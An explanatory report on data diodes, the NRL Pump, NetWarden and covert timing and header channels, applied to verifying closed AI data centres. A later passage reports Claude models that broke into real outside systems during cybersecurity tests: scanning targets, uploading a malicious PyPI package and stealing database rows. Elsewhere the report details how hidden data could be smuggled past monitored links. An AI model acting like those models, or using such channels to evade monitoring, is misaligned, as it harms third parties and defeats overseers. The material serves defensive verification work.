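# Data diodes and sanitized one-way links for verifying a closed facility

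## How a closed facility can report a result to an outsider

A data diode is hardware that lets data cross a connection in one direction and physically blocks it in the other. Power plants use data diodes to send readings out of their control networks while keeping commands from coming in. Military networks often use them in reverse, to take data in and let nothing out. A sanitized one-way link adds equipment that evens out the timing and light of each transmission, because variations in either could carry a hidden message. Such links are relevant to inspection, where an outsider needs to know whether a closed facility follows a rule, but a wire that can carry the answer can also carry secrets the facility may legitimately keep. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, and in 2026 a small group of researchers proposed one-way links for AI data centres.

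Most outside reviews still rely on people and promises. A recent example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

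Readers got that conclusion without most of the supporting evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The same terms governed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which the reviewers read a private version of Anthropic's report.

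Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Within weeks, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day that a case against publishing the material does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

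This arrangement depends on agreement. METR's staff saw the secrets, and only their word and their contract kept them from passing the secrets on. METR in turn had to trust that the internal data were genuine and complete, and the public has to trust METR. That may be enough for a company and a nonprofit under the same courts. Two rival governments have no such courts, and neither would let the other's experts spend eleven weeks inside its most valuable laboratory. Instead of a contract, they would need equipment that keeps the secrets in, lets a short result out, and gives the outsider some reason to believe the result.

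### Prover and verifier

Researchers call the two sides the prover and the verifier. The prover runs the facility and claims to follow the rules. The verifier is the outside party that checks the claim. The verdict is the short, pre-agreed result that the verifier may receive, such as pass or fail.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies a verifier who has only a trusted electricity meter outside the machines. The verifier must judge from a single curve of power over time whether the declared computation leaves room for an undeclared one. The prover has a large advantage because it controls the workload, the number formats, the clocks and the idle states. Even with a perfect meter, the verifier needs a separate check to confirm that the declared work ran at all.

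Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst of both parties. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and offers the paper as a working draft for others to correct. Each side in it is a government in league with all its domestic companies, with the best hacking capabilities in the world. They have opposite fears:

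- The prover fears that secrets will leak to the verifier. A malicious verifier wants the model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), the code and the training data, and an inspection regime gives it a pretext to put its own devices inside the building.
- The verifier fears that the prover will send hidden results past the monitoring. A malicious prover wants to run forbidden work and get the product out. Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect to be the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

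The more data the verifier's devices can access, the harder it is for the prover to hide forbidden work, but the more the verifier could steal. Cankaya names three channels through which a verifier could get stolen data out: the official link, a physical signal that crosses the facility's boundary, and the inspectors and guards, whom it might bribe or recruit. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address the prover's side in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, where they aim to make it infeasible for a prover to smuggle the results of undisclosed work out through the monitored wires.

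Cankaya rules out a box, trusted by both sides, that reads everything and reports only the verdict, because no one can yet prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden functions. He concludes that each side should trust only chips it has made at home. The two sides can therefore share only equipment simple enough for both to inspect, such as an optical splitter, a passive glass part that copies the light in one fibre into two.

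### What travels on the wire

An optical fibre is a hair-thin strand of glass that guides pulses of light. At each end, a small module called a transceiver has a laser for sending and a light detector for receiving. Many links use two fibres, one for each direction, but a data diode essentially uses only one of them.

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is its content, and a header in front of it with the information the network needs for delivery, such as addresses, lengths and counters. Some header fields have only one correct value, but the sender can choose the value of others. In IPv4, a widely used version of the Internet Protocol, every header has a 16-bit identification number that matters only if the network has to split the packet. If the packet stays whole, the sender can write any number there and the packet still arrives. A sender transmitting a thousand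 packets a second could hide 16,000 bits a second in this field.

A verifier can use a hash commitment to bind a prover to its data without seeing the data. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 function. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. The prover gives the verifier the hash and keeps the data. The verifier can later issue a challenge, a demand for the data behind a chosen hash, and the prover cannot swap in a cleaner version. A hash doesn't hide data that outsiders can guess. Someone who knows that a file contains either "yes" or "no" can hash both words and compare the results with the prover's hash, so the prover has to mix random bits into predictable data before hashing it. In Cankaya's scheme,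 the verifier receives only signed hashes, and an isolated set of computers at the facility examines the challenged data.

A hash covers the bits of a message and no other property of it. If the prover sends the same packet a millisecond later, or with slightly brighter pulses, the hash comes out identical. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want separate equipment to remove the leaks that later checks on hashed data cannot address, namely analogue and timing side channels and steganography in headers. These words have distinct meanings:

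- A side channel is a physical or timing property that carries information besides the intended message. It requires no bad intent. If a checking computer takes longer over a large model than over a small one, the delay before its verdict gives away something about the model's size.
- A covert channel is any path that someone uses on purpose to pass information that the rules do not allow. A programmer who makes the same computer wait three seconds for a secret 0 and five seconds for a secret 1 has built a covert channel out of a side channel.
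- Steganography is the hiding of a message inside permitted content or free header fields, for example by choosing between "big" and "large" in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

AI outputs give a hidden sender many choices of this last sort. Low-precision arithmetic on parallel chips produces small variations that look like noise, and a prover can blame them for a mismatch it caused on purpose. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that statistical tests can put an upper limit on the covert bandwidth this leaves but cannot eliminate it.

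### Counting the bits

Comparing such different kinds of leaks requires a common unit, the bit. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three answers distinguish eight possibilities, and k answers distinguish 2^k. A message that can take N distinguishable forms therefore carries at most log₂(N) bits.

If a facility releases a pass-or-fail verdict exactly on the hour, the message has two possible forms and carries 1 bit. If the sender can instead release it at any second within the hour, the message has 3,600 × 2 = 7,200 possible forms and can carry log₂(7,200), or about 12.8 bits. The choice of second adds about 11.8 bits without changing the wording of the verdict.

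The number of forms a verdict can take depends on how finely the receiver can tell them apart, so more information can leak if the receiver has a more precise clock. The table shows how many hourly verdicts a sender would need in order to leak a 256-bit encryption key, assuming the sender controls both the verdict and its timing.

| When the sender may release the verdict | Forms (N) | Bits per verdict, at most | Verdicts needed for a 256-bit key |
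|---|---|---|---|
| On the hour only | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| At any second in the hour | 7,200 | 12.8 | 20 |
| At any millisecond in the hour | 7.2 million | 22.8 | 12 |
| At any microsecond in the hour | 7.2 billion | 32.7 | 8 |

The first row is safer than it looks from its number alone. A sender who can leak data only through the verdict has to report "fail" about half the time, whatever the true result, which will prompt an investigation. A sender who controls the timing can report "pass" every hour, encode data in which of the 3,600 seconds it chooses, and leak the key in 22 hours without ever reporting "fail". Holding each verdict until the start of the next hour removes the timing channel, provided that the sender cannot influence the clock that releases it.

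Counting the forms a message can take gives an upper limit on the information it carries. If the sender is honest and everyone expects a pass 99 times in 100, a pass-or-fail verdict carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the result is rarely a surprise. A designer who suspects the sender cannot rely on that lower figure and has to count every possible form, including silence, which is easy to overlook. If the sender can also withhold the verdict, there are three forms and the limit is about 1.6 bits. The count does not measure how valuable the leaked information is, and even a single bit can be very valuable if it answers the right question.

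METR's headline figure was a multiplier between 1.0 and 3.0, given to one decimal place, so it had 21 possible values and carried at most 4.4 bits. A page of prose can carry thousands of bits, and no simple device can tell which of them are secret, so a person has to read and redact the page, as Anthropic did.

### An opponent who fears exposure

How much leakage the parties can put up with depends on the opponent they expect. Cryptographers traditionally considered two kinds, one who follows the procedure and merely tries to learn from what passes by, and one who will try anything. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described a case in between, the covert adversary, who cheats only if it expects to escape detection. As Cankaya summarises their idea, cheating does not pay when

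chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating.

If exposure would harm a state a hundred times as much as a violation could benefit it, any chance of detection above 1% is enough to deter it. Random checks can reach such levels with little effort, because the risk of detection grows with every repeated violation. Suppose a verifier examines a random 1% of all records and always recognizes a false one. A single false record has a 99% chance of escaping, but a prover whose secret project requires 300 false records has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting them all through. Cankaya points out that an openly hostile attacker can keep trying after it fails, whereas a covert adversary loses by failing once. The system as a whole therefore does not have to be perfect, as long as any evasion is either very likely to be detected or too small to matter.

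This reasoning depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a treaty on AI. Cankaya calls the threat model under-developed and asks readers what scale of evasion would be consequential. The consequences of being caught also depend on whether the verifier can attribute a failed check to cheating. A hash mismatch may point to fraud, but a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or a fault in the checking software produces the same mismatch. If the prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, detection is a much weaker deterrent, but if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement soon collapses because of false alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for its typical errors and to agree beforehand on steps of further disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. An attacker can also test methods secretly on a replica and use only those that worked,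 which lowers the chance of detection below what the designers calculated.

Deterrence also serves the verifier better than the prover. A verifier who discovers forbidden work late can still respond, but a prover cannot recover stolen model weights, even if it can prove the theft. The weights are valuable enough that a verifier might accept being caught stealing them, so the prover has reason to want a link that physically cannot carry much more than the verdict.

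## The optical data diode

An engineer can turn an ordinary fibre link into a data diode by keeping only the laser on the sending side, the detector on the receiving side and a single fibre between them. With no laser on the receiving side and no detector on the sending side, data cannot travel back. Software cannot restore the missing parts, so the link stays one-way even if an attacker controls the computers on both sides.

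Engineers call those computers proxies. One sits on each side of the diode and translates between normal network traffic and a stream that needs no reply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the whole assembly a unidirectional gateway. Its glossary entry repeats a definition from the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, which covers industrial control systems. In that definition, the hardware lets data through one way and is physically unable to send anything back, while the software copies databases and emulates the servers and devices on the far side.

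### Inside a commercial diode

The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode is an aluminium box from the Dutch company Fox Crypto. It comes in versions for 1 and 10 gigabits a second. As van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh explain in *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (2023), a detector in the box turns incoming light into an electrical signal, and a light source at the other end of the circuit turns the signal back into light for the receiving network. The box contains no software, programmable logic or memory, and nobody can change its function after manufacture.

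The sending side of the box has two fibres, but only one carries data. Network equipment usually treats a link as broken if no light comes back, so the box sends back light of its own. This light carries no data from the receiving network. But if someone on the receiving side could switch the box off and on, they could signal to the sender by making the light vanish and return. At one bit every ten seconds, a 256-bit encryption key would cross the diode in the forbidden direction in 43 minutes. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that the receiving network cannot control.

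The output port also contains a light detector, probably because the makers used a standard transceiver. Nothing connects to this detector's electrical output, according to *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023). Light from the receiving network can enter the box, but the signal should stop at the detector unless a trace leaks into the power supply. MIRI's 2026 design for AI data centres adds optical isolators and a monitor on the blocked direction.

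### Sending without a reply

Most programs exchange data over the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which requires replies from the receiver. The sender first transmits a short opening packet, waits for the receiver to confirm it, and acknowledges the confirmation. It then sends the content and resends anything the receiver does not acknowledge. Across a diode, the opening packet arrives but the receiver's reply cannot return, so the sender retries a few times and gives up without sending any content.

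The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) has no opening exchange and no acknowledgements, and van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh name it as one that works across their diode. The proxies convert between the two protocols. If a power plant wants to copy its readings to an office database, a typical transfer runs as follows:

1. The plant's database opens a normal TCP connection to the sending proxy, which acknowledges the data in place of the office.
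2. The sending proxy cuts the data into numbered packets, adds some redundant ones and a hash of the whole, and sends everything through the diode at a steady pace.
3. The receiving proxy puts the packets in order, discards duplicates, repairs gaps from the redundant packets and checks the result against the hash.
4. The receiving proxy opens its own TCP connection to the office database and delivers the readings.

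The acknowledgement in step 1 means only that the sending proxy has the data. If packets go missing later, the receiving proxy can detect a gap in the numbering but cannot request another copy, so someone in the office may have to telephone the plant. Some military devices return acknowledgements under tight control, but the timing of an acknowledgement can carry information.

With a pure diode, the sending proxy has to send enough extra data in advance. Suppose each packet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost, independently of all the others. If the proxy sends everything twice, a packet is missing only when both copies fail, which has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Doubling the traffic has made missing packets a thousand times rarer. That is plenty for a short message, but not for a file of a million packets (about 1.4 gigabytes):

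| Method | Extra traffic | Packets missing on average | Chance that the whole file arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send once | None | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| Send twice | 100% | 1 | 37% |
| Send three times | 200% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Add 5 spare packets to every 100 | 5% | 0.0001 | Over 99.99% |

The last row uses an error-correcting code. In the simplest such code, the proxy adds up a group of packets bit by bit, without carrying, and sends the sum as a spare packet. If one packet is lost, the receiver can recover it from the sum and the other packets. More elaborate codes produce five spares from every hundred packets. The receiver can rebuild the originals from any 100 of the 105, so a group fails only if it loses six or more. The code does so much better than repetition because a spare can replace any packet in its group, whereas a second copy can replace only the packet it duplicates.

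Real losses tend to come in bursts, which the calculation does not account for. If the receiving proxy stalls for ten milliseconds on a 1-gigabit link, it misses nearly 900 packets in a row, and neither five spare packets per hundred nor a second copy sent directly after the first will help. Engineers can send the second copy later, spread each group of packets over a longer time, or keep the sending rate well below what the receiver can handle.

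### Inward and outward use

An owner can point a diode in either direction, and the choice determines what it protects. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh give several examples of inward use, in which data can enter a secret network but cannot leave through the diode. Users of such a network can receive e-mail, files from the internet and software updates, and police or intelligence agencies can feed in intercepted phone traffic for analysis. A malicious attachment can also enter and delete or falsify the network's files, though it cannot send them out through the diode.

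When a data diode points outward, readings leave the plant and no command enters. Engineers in an office can follow temperatures and pressures in real time, and a hacker who takes over the office network cannot use the diode to open a valve. This protects the plant's operation but not its information. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh consider only the threat of data moving from the receiving side to the sending side, and their assurances about covert channels apply only to that direction. In the permitted direction, the diode passes on everything it receives without interpreting it.

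A malicious program inside the plant could therefore use the full speed of the link. On the 1-gigabit version, sending a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a microsecond. Sending one terabyte, roughly the weights of a trillion-parameter AI model stored at one byte each, takes 2 hours and 13 minutes, or 13 minutes on the 10-gigabit version. To stay hidden, the program could instead encode data in the pauses between ordinary packets. The box has no memory to hold packets back, so the pattern of pauses reaches the other side.

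A verdict has to leave the facility, so the diode on its path must point outwards. This removes one of the prover's worries by keeping the verifier from sending commands or malware into the building over that wire. But an outward diode alone cannot keep the facility's data in, because a verifier's device inside the building could write stolen weights into the permitted stream, and the prover could use the same stream to send out the results of forbidden work.

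A verifier who also wants to send challenges needs a path into the facility. Adding a second diode pointing inwards would provide it, but the two diodes together make a two-way connection, over which an attacker could again send instructions and collect the results. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that every diode between the same two networks points the same way, so their assurances do not cover a verification scheme with one diode for challenges and another for verdicts unless something else breaks the loop.

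### Official rules and guidance

*Diodes* (2025), a section of the national information security manual from New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), sets binding rules for the country's government agencies. Any one-way gateway involving a network classified Confidential or higher must use a high-assurance diode, even if the network on the other side has the same classification. For a network at the lower Restricted level, a diode with a basic evaluation is enough. Links between a network reserved for New Zealand eyes only and a foreign network must meet an additional minimum.

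GCSB also advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change may indicate an attack. This is the only check in the section that addresses misuse of the permitted direction, and it works best against bulk theft. If a plant sends one gigabyte a day and the alarm triggers only when the volume changes by more than 5%, a thief can add 50 megabytes every day without triggering it. A thief who replaces ordinary readings with stolen data of the same length does not change the volume.

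Draft guidance issued by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff in February 2022 covers the outward use. It describes an acceptable plant network with five concentric security levels. Safety and security systems sit at level 4, the innermost, and data may flow only outwards from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2. The staff prefer hardware for these one-way flows, such as a link with a transmitter at the higher level, a receiver at the lower level and no software to enforce the direction.

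The NRC staff also warn in the draft that a data diode alone does not give adequate protection. An attacker can get around it through a tampered component from a supplier, a memory stick, a wireless connection or physical access to the plant. Because the diode stops software updates from reaching the protected systems over the network, plant staff have to bring them in by one of these routes, and the draft calls for checks that each update contains no known malware and has not changed in transit.

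The NRC published the final guide on 3 February 2023. *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* (Gavrilas, 2023) attributes the staff's revision partly to concerns that the commission's advisers on reactor safety raised in 2021 about one-way communication that does not depend on software. The guide does not require any plant to buy a diode. Such guides describe methods that the staff accept, and an operator may meet the regulations in another way, as the NRC's newer guide, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), explains.

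### What evaluators tested and assumed

Many governments certify security products under a shared standard, the Common Criteria, which has seven evaluation levels. At higher levels, evaluators examine the design and its documentation more rigorously. The Fort Fox diode is certified at level 7 with two additional requirements, which is feasible largely because the device has so few functions.

Ton's report covers the evaluation of the diode by Riscure, a laboratory in Delft. The evaluators spent all ten days of testing on perturbation attacks, which try to make a device misbehave by disturbing it. They also measured how much a signal weakens between the unused detector in the output port and the power supply. They concluded that no signal from the receiving network can reach the other connections, but the full results are not public. Parties to a treaty with a leak budget would find a pass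 less useful than measurements of how faint the remaining signal was and how many bits a second it could carry.

Riscure had tested the same model for an earlier certificate in Singapore. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certification Report for Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode* (2020) records that when evaluators varied the input power, the internal converter supplied either 3.3 volts or nothing. Intermediate voltages might have offered a subtler way to signal than switching the box off and on. The agency limited its evaluation to the one-way flow, excluding operating systems and other software. The certificate therefore covers the diode in the complete gateway but not the proxies on either side of it. A faulty proxy cannot reverse the flow, but it can lose data, corrupt it or send the wrong data.

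The certificate also depends on conditions at the site. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that the two networks have no other connection, that the receiving side cannot influence the power supply, and that the owner guards the box as strictly as the more sensitive network requires. Ton calls the product "critically dependent" on its surroundings and on the delivery procedure, since someone could tamper with the box before it arrives.

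TrustCB's *Certificate* (2023) is valid until September 2028. The Dutch certification body reissued it in December 2025 under the company name Sentyron. The international agreement behind the Common Criteria obliges other members to recognise it only up to level 2. Under the European agreement, recognition stops at level 4 for this diode, though it goes higher for products in some technical fields. Even friendly governments have therefore not agreed to rely on the most demanding parts of this evaluation. Two rivals would probably want to pick boxes at random, open them and repeat the measurements themselves, which is far more practical for a box without software or memory than for a computer.

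### Why not a firewall rule?

A firewall can also enforce one-way traffic. It is a computer that forwards or blocks each packet according to a list of rules, which *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* notes can be complex. This makes a firewall more flexible than a diode, but the path in the blocked direction still exists. A mistake in the rules, a flaw in the firewall's software, or a temporary exception that an administrator forgets to remove can open that path.

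In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic began looking for such cases only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and it missed one incident from January until August. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

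Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the models needed two-way network traffic. One model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into a company's web application. Another registered an e-mail address, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 real systems ran. A third took passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

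An inward diode on the only outside connection would have stopped all of this, because the first packet of every scan, login and upload has to leave the test network. An outward diode would also have stopped these attacks, since each connection would have failed without a reply. But it would have been a poor choice for containing a hacker, who could still send out stolen data or attack any system that acts on a single unanswered packet. For tests that need no outside data, leaving the cable out is cheaper and safer than either diode. An inward diode is worth having if the testers want to bring in new software without opening a way out.

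A diode protects only the connection it is installed on. Anthropic attributed the open path to a misunderstanding with its partner. If that path ran over a connection nobody had listed, a diode on the official one would not have blocked it. The testers would also have needed to check for other routes, as van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh require. If a model runs outside the test network, it has to send commands in and read the results, so that link must remain two-way and needs some other protection.

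OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Removing the return path would also have closed that type of opening, but only on that connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The testers would therefore have had no reason to install a diode.

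A diode also would not have changed how the models behaved. Anthropic found that they had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

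## Two devices that remove timing signals: the NRL Pump and NetWarden

A sender on a pure data diode never learns whether its data arrived. In the 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) developed the NRL Pump, which returns acknowledgements but limits how much information their timing can carry. NetWarden, a 2020 system for ordinary network traffic, rewrites packet headers and disrupts suspicious timing. Both allow some leakage in exchange for a faster or more reliable connection.

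### Why the moment of an acknowledgement is a channel

The Pump sits between a less secret network, Low, and a more secret one, High. Messages travel from Low to High, and only acknowledgements come back. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) assumes that an attacker has planted hidden programs in both networks and is using the one in High to send secrets to the one in Low.

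An ordinary relay between the networks stores each message in a buffer, acknowledges it to Low and passes it on when High is ready. While the buffer has room, how quickly Low gets an acknowledgement depends only on the relay. Once the buffer is full, the relay cannot accept another message until High takes one out. The program in High can therefore refuse messages until the buffer fills, and then control when Low receives each acknowledgement. The acknowledgements all have the same content, so a filter that reads them would find nothing wrong.

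Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, give the example of a program in High that can make each acknowledgement take either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Let N(k) be the number of different signal sequences that last exactly k milliseconds. Every sequence ends with either a 1-millisecond or a 2-millisecond signal, so

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The channel can therefore carry log₂(1.618), or about 0.69, bits per millisecond, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in 0.37 seconds. If the program can also choose delays of 3, 4 or more milliseconds, the limit rises to 1 bit per millisecond. In general, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst case at one bit per shortest possible acknowledgement time.

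The relay could close this channel by sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals, but the interval would have to be as long as High's slowest response. If High usually takes 2 milliseconds per message but occasionally takes 200, Low could send only five messages a second instead of several hundred.

### How the Pump narrows the channel

The Pump keeps the relay's buffer but separates the acknowledgement to Low from High's response to any single message:

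1. Low sends a message, and the Pump stores it.
2. The Pump calculates how long High took, on average, to acknowledge the last m messages.
3. It chooses a random delay around that average, waits, and acknowledges the message to Low.
4. Meanwhile, it delivers stored messages to High and deletes each one when High acknowledges it.

The average keeps the two networks at about the same speed. If the Pump acknowledged messages faster than High could take them, the buffer would fill and High would regain control of the timing. If it acknowledged them more slowly, High would sit idle. The average also weakens any signal, because one delayed response from High changes the average by only 1/m of the delay.

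The random part of the delay follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common but there is no maximum. Kang and Moskowitz rejected a uniform distribution because it has a maximum. If the random delay could never exceed 10 milliseconds, an acknowledgement after 11 would be an unmistakable signal. A real device still needs a time limit so that no message waits forever, but the limit can be far above the average delay.

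Kang and Moskowitz then considered how an attacker might get around this. The program in High could respond quickly m times to bring the average down, pause until the buffer filled, and then send one clear signal. Each signal would take more than 2m times the shortest acknowledgement time. The program could also try to signal by shifting the average itself, but small shifts disappear in the random delays and large ones take a long time. They concluded that the capacity is at most

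1 / (n × shortest acknowledgement time),

where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold and m is at least as large. With a shortest time of 1 millisecond and room for 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits a second to 10. That is a hundredfold improvement, but a 256-bit key would still get out in 26 seconds.

The bound is also weaker than the formula suggests, because Kang and Moskowitz derived it from three attack strategies. They judged that combining the three would not help an attacker much, but a different strategy might still do better. In *Discussion of a statistical channel* (1994), Moskowitz and Kang described a new type of covert channel that had arisen in their work with the Pump and asked experts in information theory and statistics for advice.

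### An independent test and a stricter version

In *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues at the University of Arizona compared their own version of the Pump with a plain store-and-forward relay. They ran both on 66-megahertz Intel 486 computers. A program in High delayed an acknowledgement by 250 milliseconds to signal a 1 and sent it at once to signal a 0. They estimated that the plain relay could leak about 33 bits a second. The Pump transferred data 10 to 12% more slowly than the relay.

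Kang and Moskowitz promised almost no loss of performance only for cases where no hidden program was slowing High down, so the Arizona measurements do not contradict them. The measurements do show that the settings matter. When the Pump averaged over only 30 packets and the attacker spent about 100 packets on each bit, the signal was still plainly visible in Low's acknowledgement times.

Ogurtsov and colleagues made the more basic objection that nobody could say exactly how much information the moving average carries. It is a number with many digits that passes from the High side of the Pump to the Low side with every packet, although High can change it only gradually. They proposed a Quantized Pump, in which the High side may send the Low side exactly one bit every T seconds, telling it to raise or lower the rate at which it accepts data. If the two halves have no other connection, such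 as a shared processor, the leak cannot exceed 1/T bits per second, whatever strategy the attacker uses.

Notice of a slowdown reaches the Low side late, so the Quantized Pump needs a buffer large enough to hold everything that arrives in the meantime. Ogurtsov and colleagues designed three versions, which differ in how they respond to the bit for "lower". The table assumes that Low sends at most 100 kilobytes a second, that one step is 10 kilobytes a second, and that T is 10 seconds. Under these assumptions, all three versions leak at most 0.1 bits a second, and leaking a 256-bit key at that rate takes about 43 minutes.

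| Response to "lower" | Largest buffer needed | Throughput compared with the plain relay |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the rate by one step | 5.5 megabytes | About 100% |
| Double the reduction each time in a row | 2.9 megabytes | About 90% |
| Stop for one period, then climb back | 1 megabyte | About 40% |

The version with the largest buffer would be the obvious choice today because memory is cheaper than it was in the 1990s. It performed slightly better than the original Pump in the Arizona tests, and both parties to an agreement could calculate its limit for themselves.

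### From theory to a working Pump

NRL built two software prototypes, one that delayed the acknowledgements applications send each other and one that delayed TCP's. The TCP version was faster but could lose messages. High's network software acknowledges data before the application has saved it, so the Pump could delete its copy of a message that High then lost in a crash. Kang and colleagues decided to build the final Pump around application acknowledgements. The application prototype was too slow, though, because it wrote every message to disk before acknowledging it.

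A program in High can also signal by breaking its connection on purpose, because the Pump has to notify Low when High is unreachable. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, limited this channel by setting a minimum time between reconnections and recording connections that fail often. They estimated the remaining leak at roughly one bit per connection in each minimum reconnection period. With ten connections and a one-minute minimum, that would be about 10 bits a minute. They considered it impossible to eliminate every covert channel from a device with realistic functions.

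The laboratory built the Pump, but Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, who traced more than ten years of the project, report difficulties with manufacturing and certification. An evaluator has to examine a Pump's software, memory and rules for recovering from failures, none of which the Fort Fox diode has.

In a verification scheme, the Pump would suit the path that carries challenges into the facility. The verifier could learn that a challenge had arrived, while the facility could limit what else the acknowledgement revealed. A verdict has to travel out of the facility, from the more secret side to the less secret one, and the Pump blocks all content in that direction.

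### NetWarden and the active warden

NetWarden works on outgoing traffic. The idea behind it goes back to 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons imagined two prisoners who may exchange letters only if a warden can read them, so they hide an escape plan in innocent-looking text. Ross Anderson and Fabien Petitcolas later discussed the difference between a passive warden, who only reads the letters, and an active warden, who also changes them to destroy hidden messages. In 2002, Gina Fisk and colleagues applied the active warden to internet traffic.

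In *NetWarden*, Xing, Kang and Chen (2020) put such a warden into a programmable network switch that connects a rack of servers to the outside. They assume an attacker controls a server completely and wants to send secrets to an accomplice without putting them in the payload. The switch has to be trustworthy.

The switch rewrites header fields as packets pass through. It clears unused bits and can reset the counter that limits how many networks a packet may cross. It must handle other fields more carefully because the connection depends on them. The table lists the four header channels that Xing and colleagues tested.

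| Header field | Normal purpose | NetWarden's change | Hidden bits before | Hidden bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP identification number | Matches the pieces of a split packet | Replaces it with a random number | 16 per packet | 0 |
| TCP initial sequence number | Starts the numbering of the data | Shifts all numbers in the connection by the same amount | 32 per connection | 0 |
| TCP acknowledgement number | Confirms how much data arrived | Holds back partial confirmations | 11 per packet | 0 |
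| TCP receive window | States how much more data the receiver can take | Clears the lowest bits | 16 per packet | 2 per packet |

A company that trusts its own switch can use random identification numbers. Two rivals would do better to set the number to zero, because anyone can check that it is zero, while a malicious switch could hide a message in numbers that look random.

### Fast and slow paths

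A switch can change a header in nanoseconds but cannot run complicated programs, so Xing and colleagues divided the work. On the fast path, the switch hardware inspects every packet, rewrites headers and measures the gaps between packets. It counts how many gaps fall into each of a few ranges and compares the counts with those of normal traffic.

If a connection looks suspicious, the hardware passes the exact gaps between its packets to the slow path, where software runs a fuller statistical test. If the connection fails that test too, a server next to the switch holds the connection's packets and releases them in bursts, which destroys the pattern of gaps.

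Holding packets slows a TCP connection because the sender waits for acknowledgements before it sends more data. NetWarden compensates by acknowledging data before the real receiver does and keeping a copy in case a packet gets lost. The Pump also sends its own acknowledgement in place of the receiver's, but to protect a secret rather than to maintain speed.

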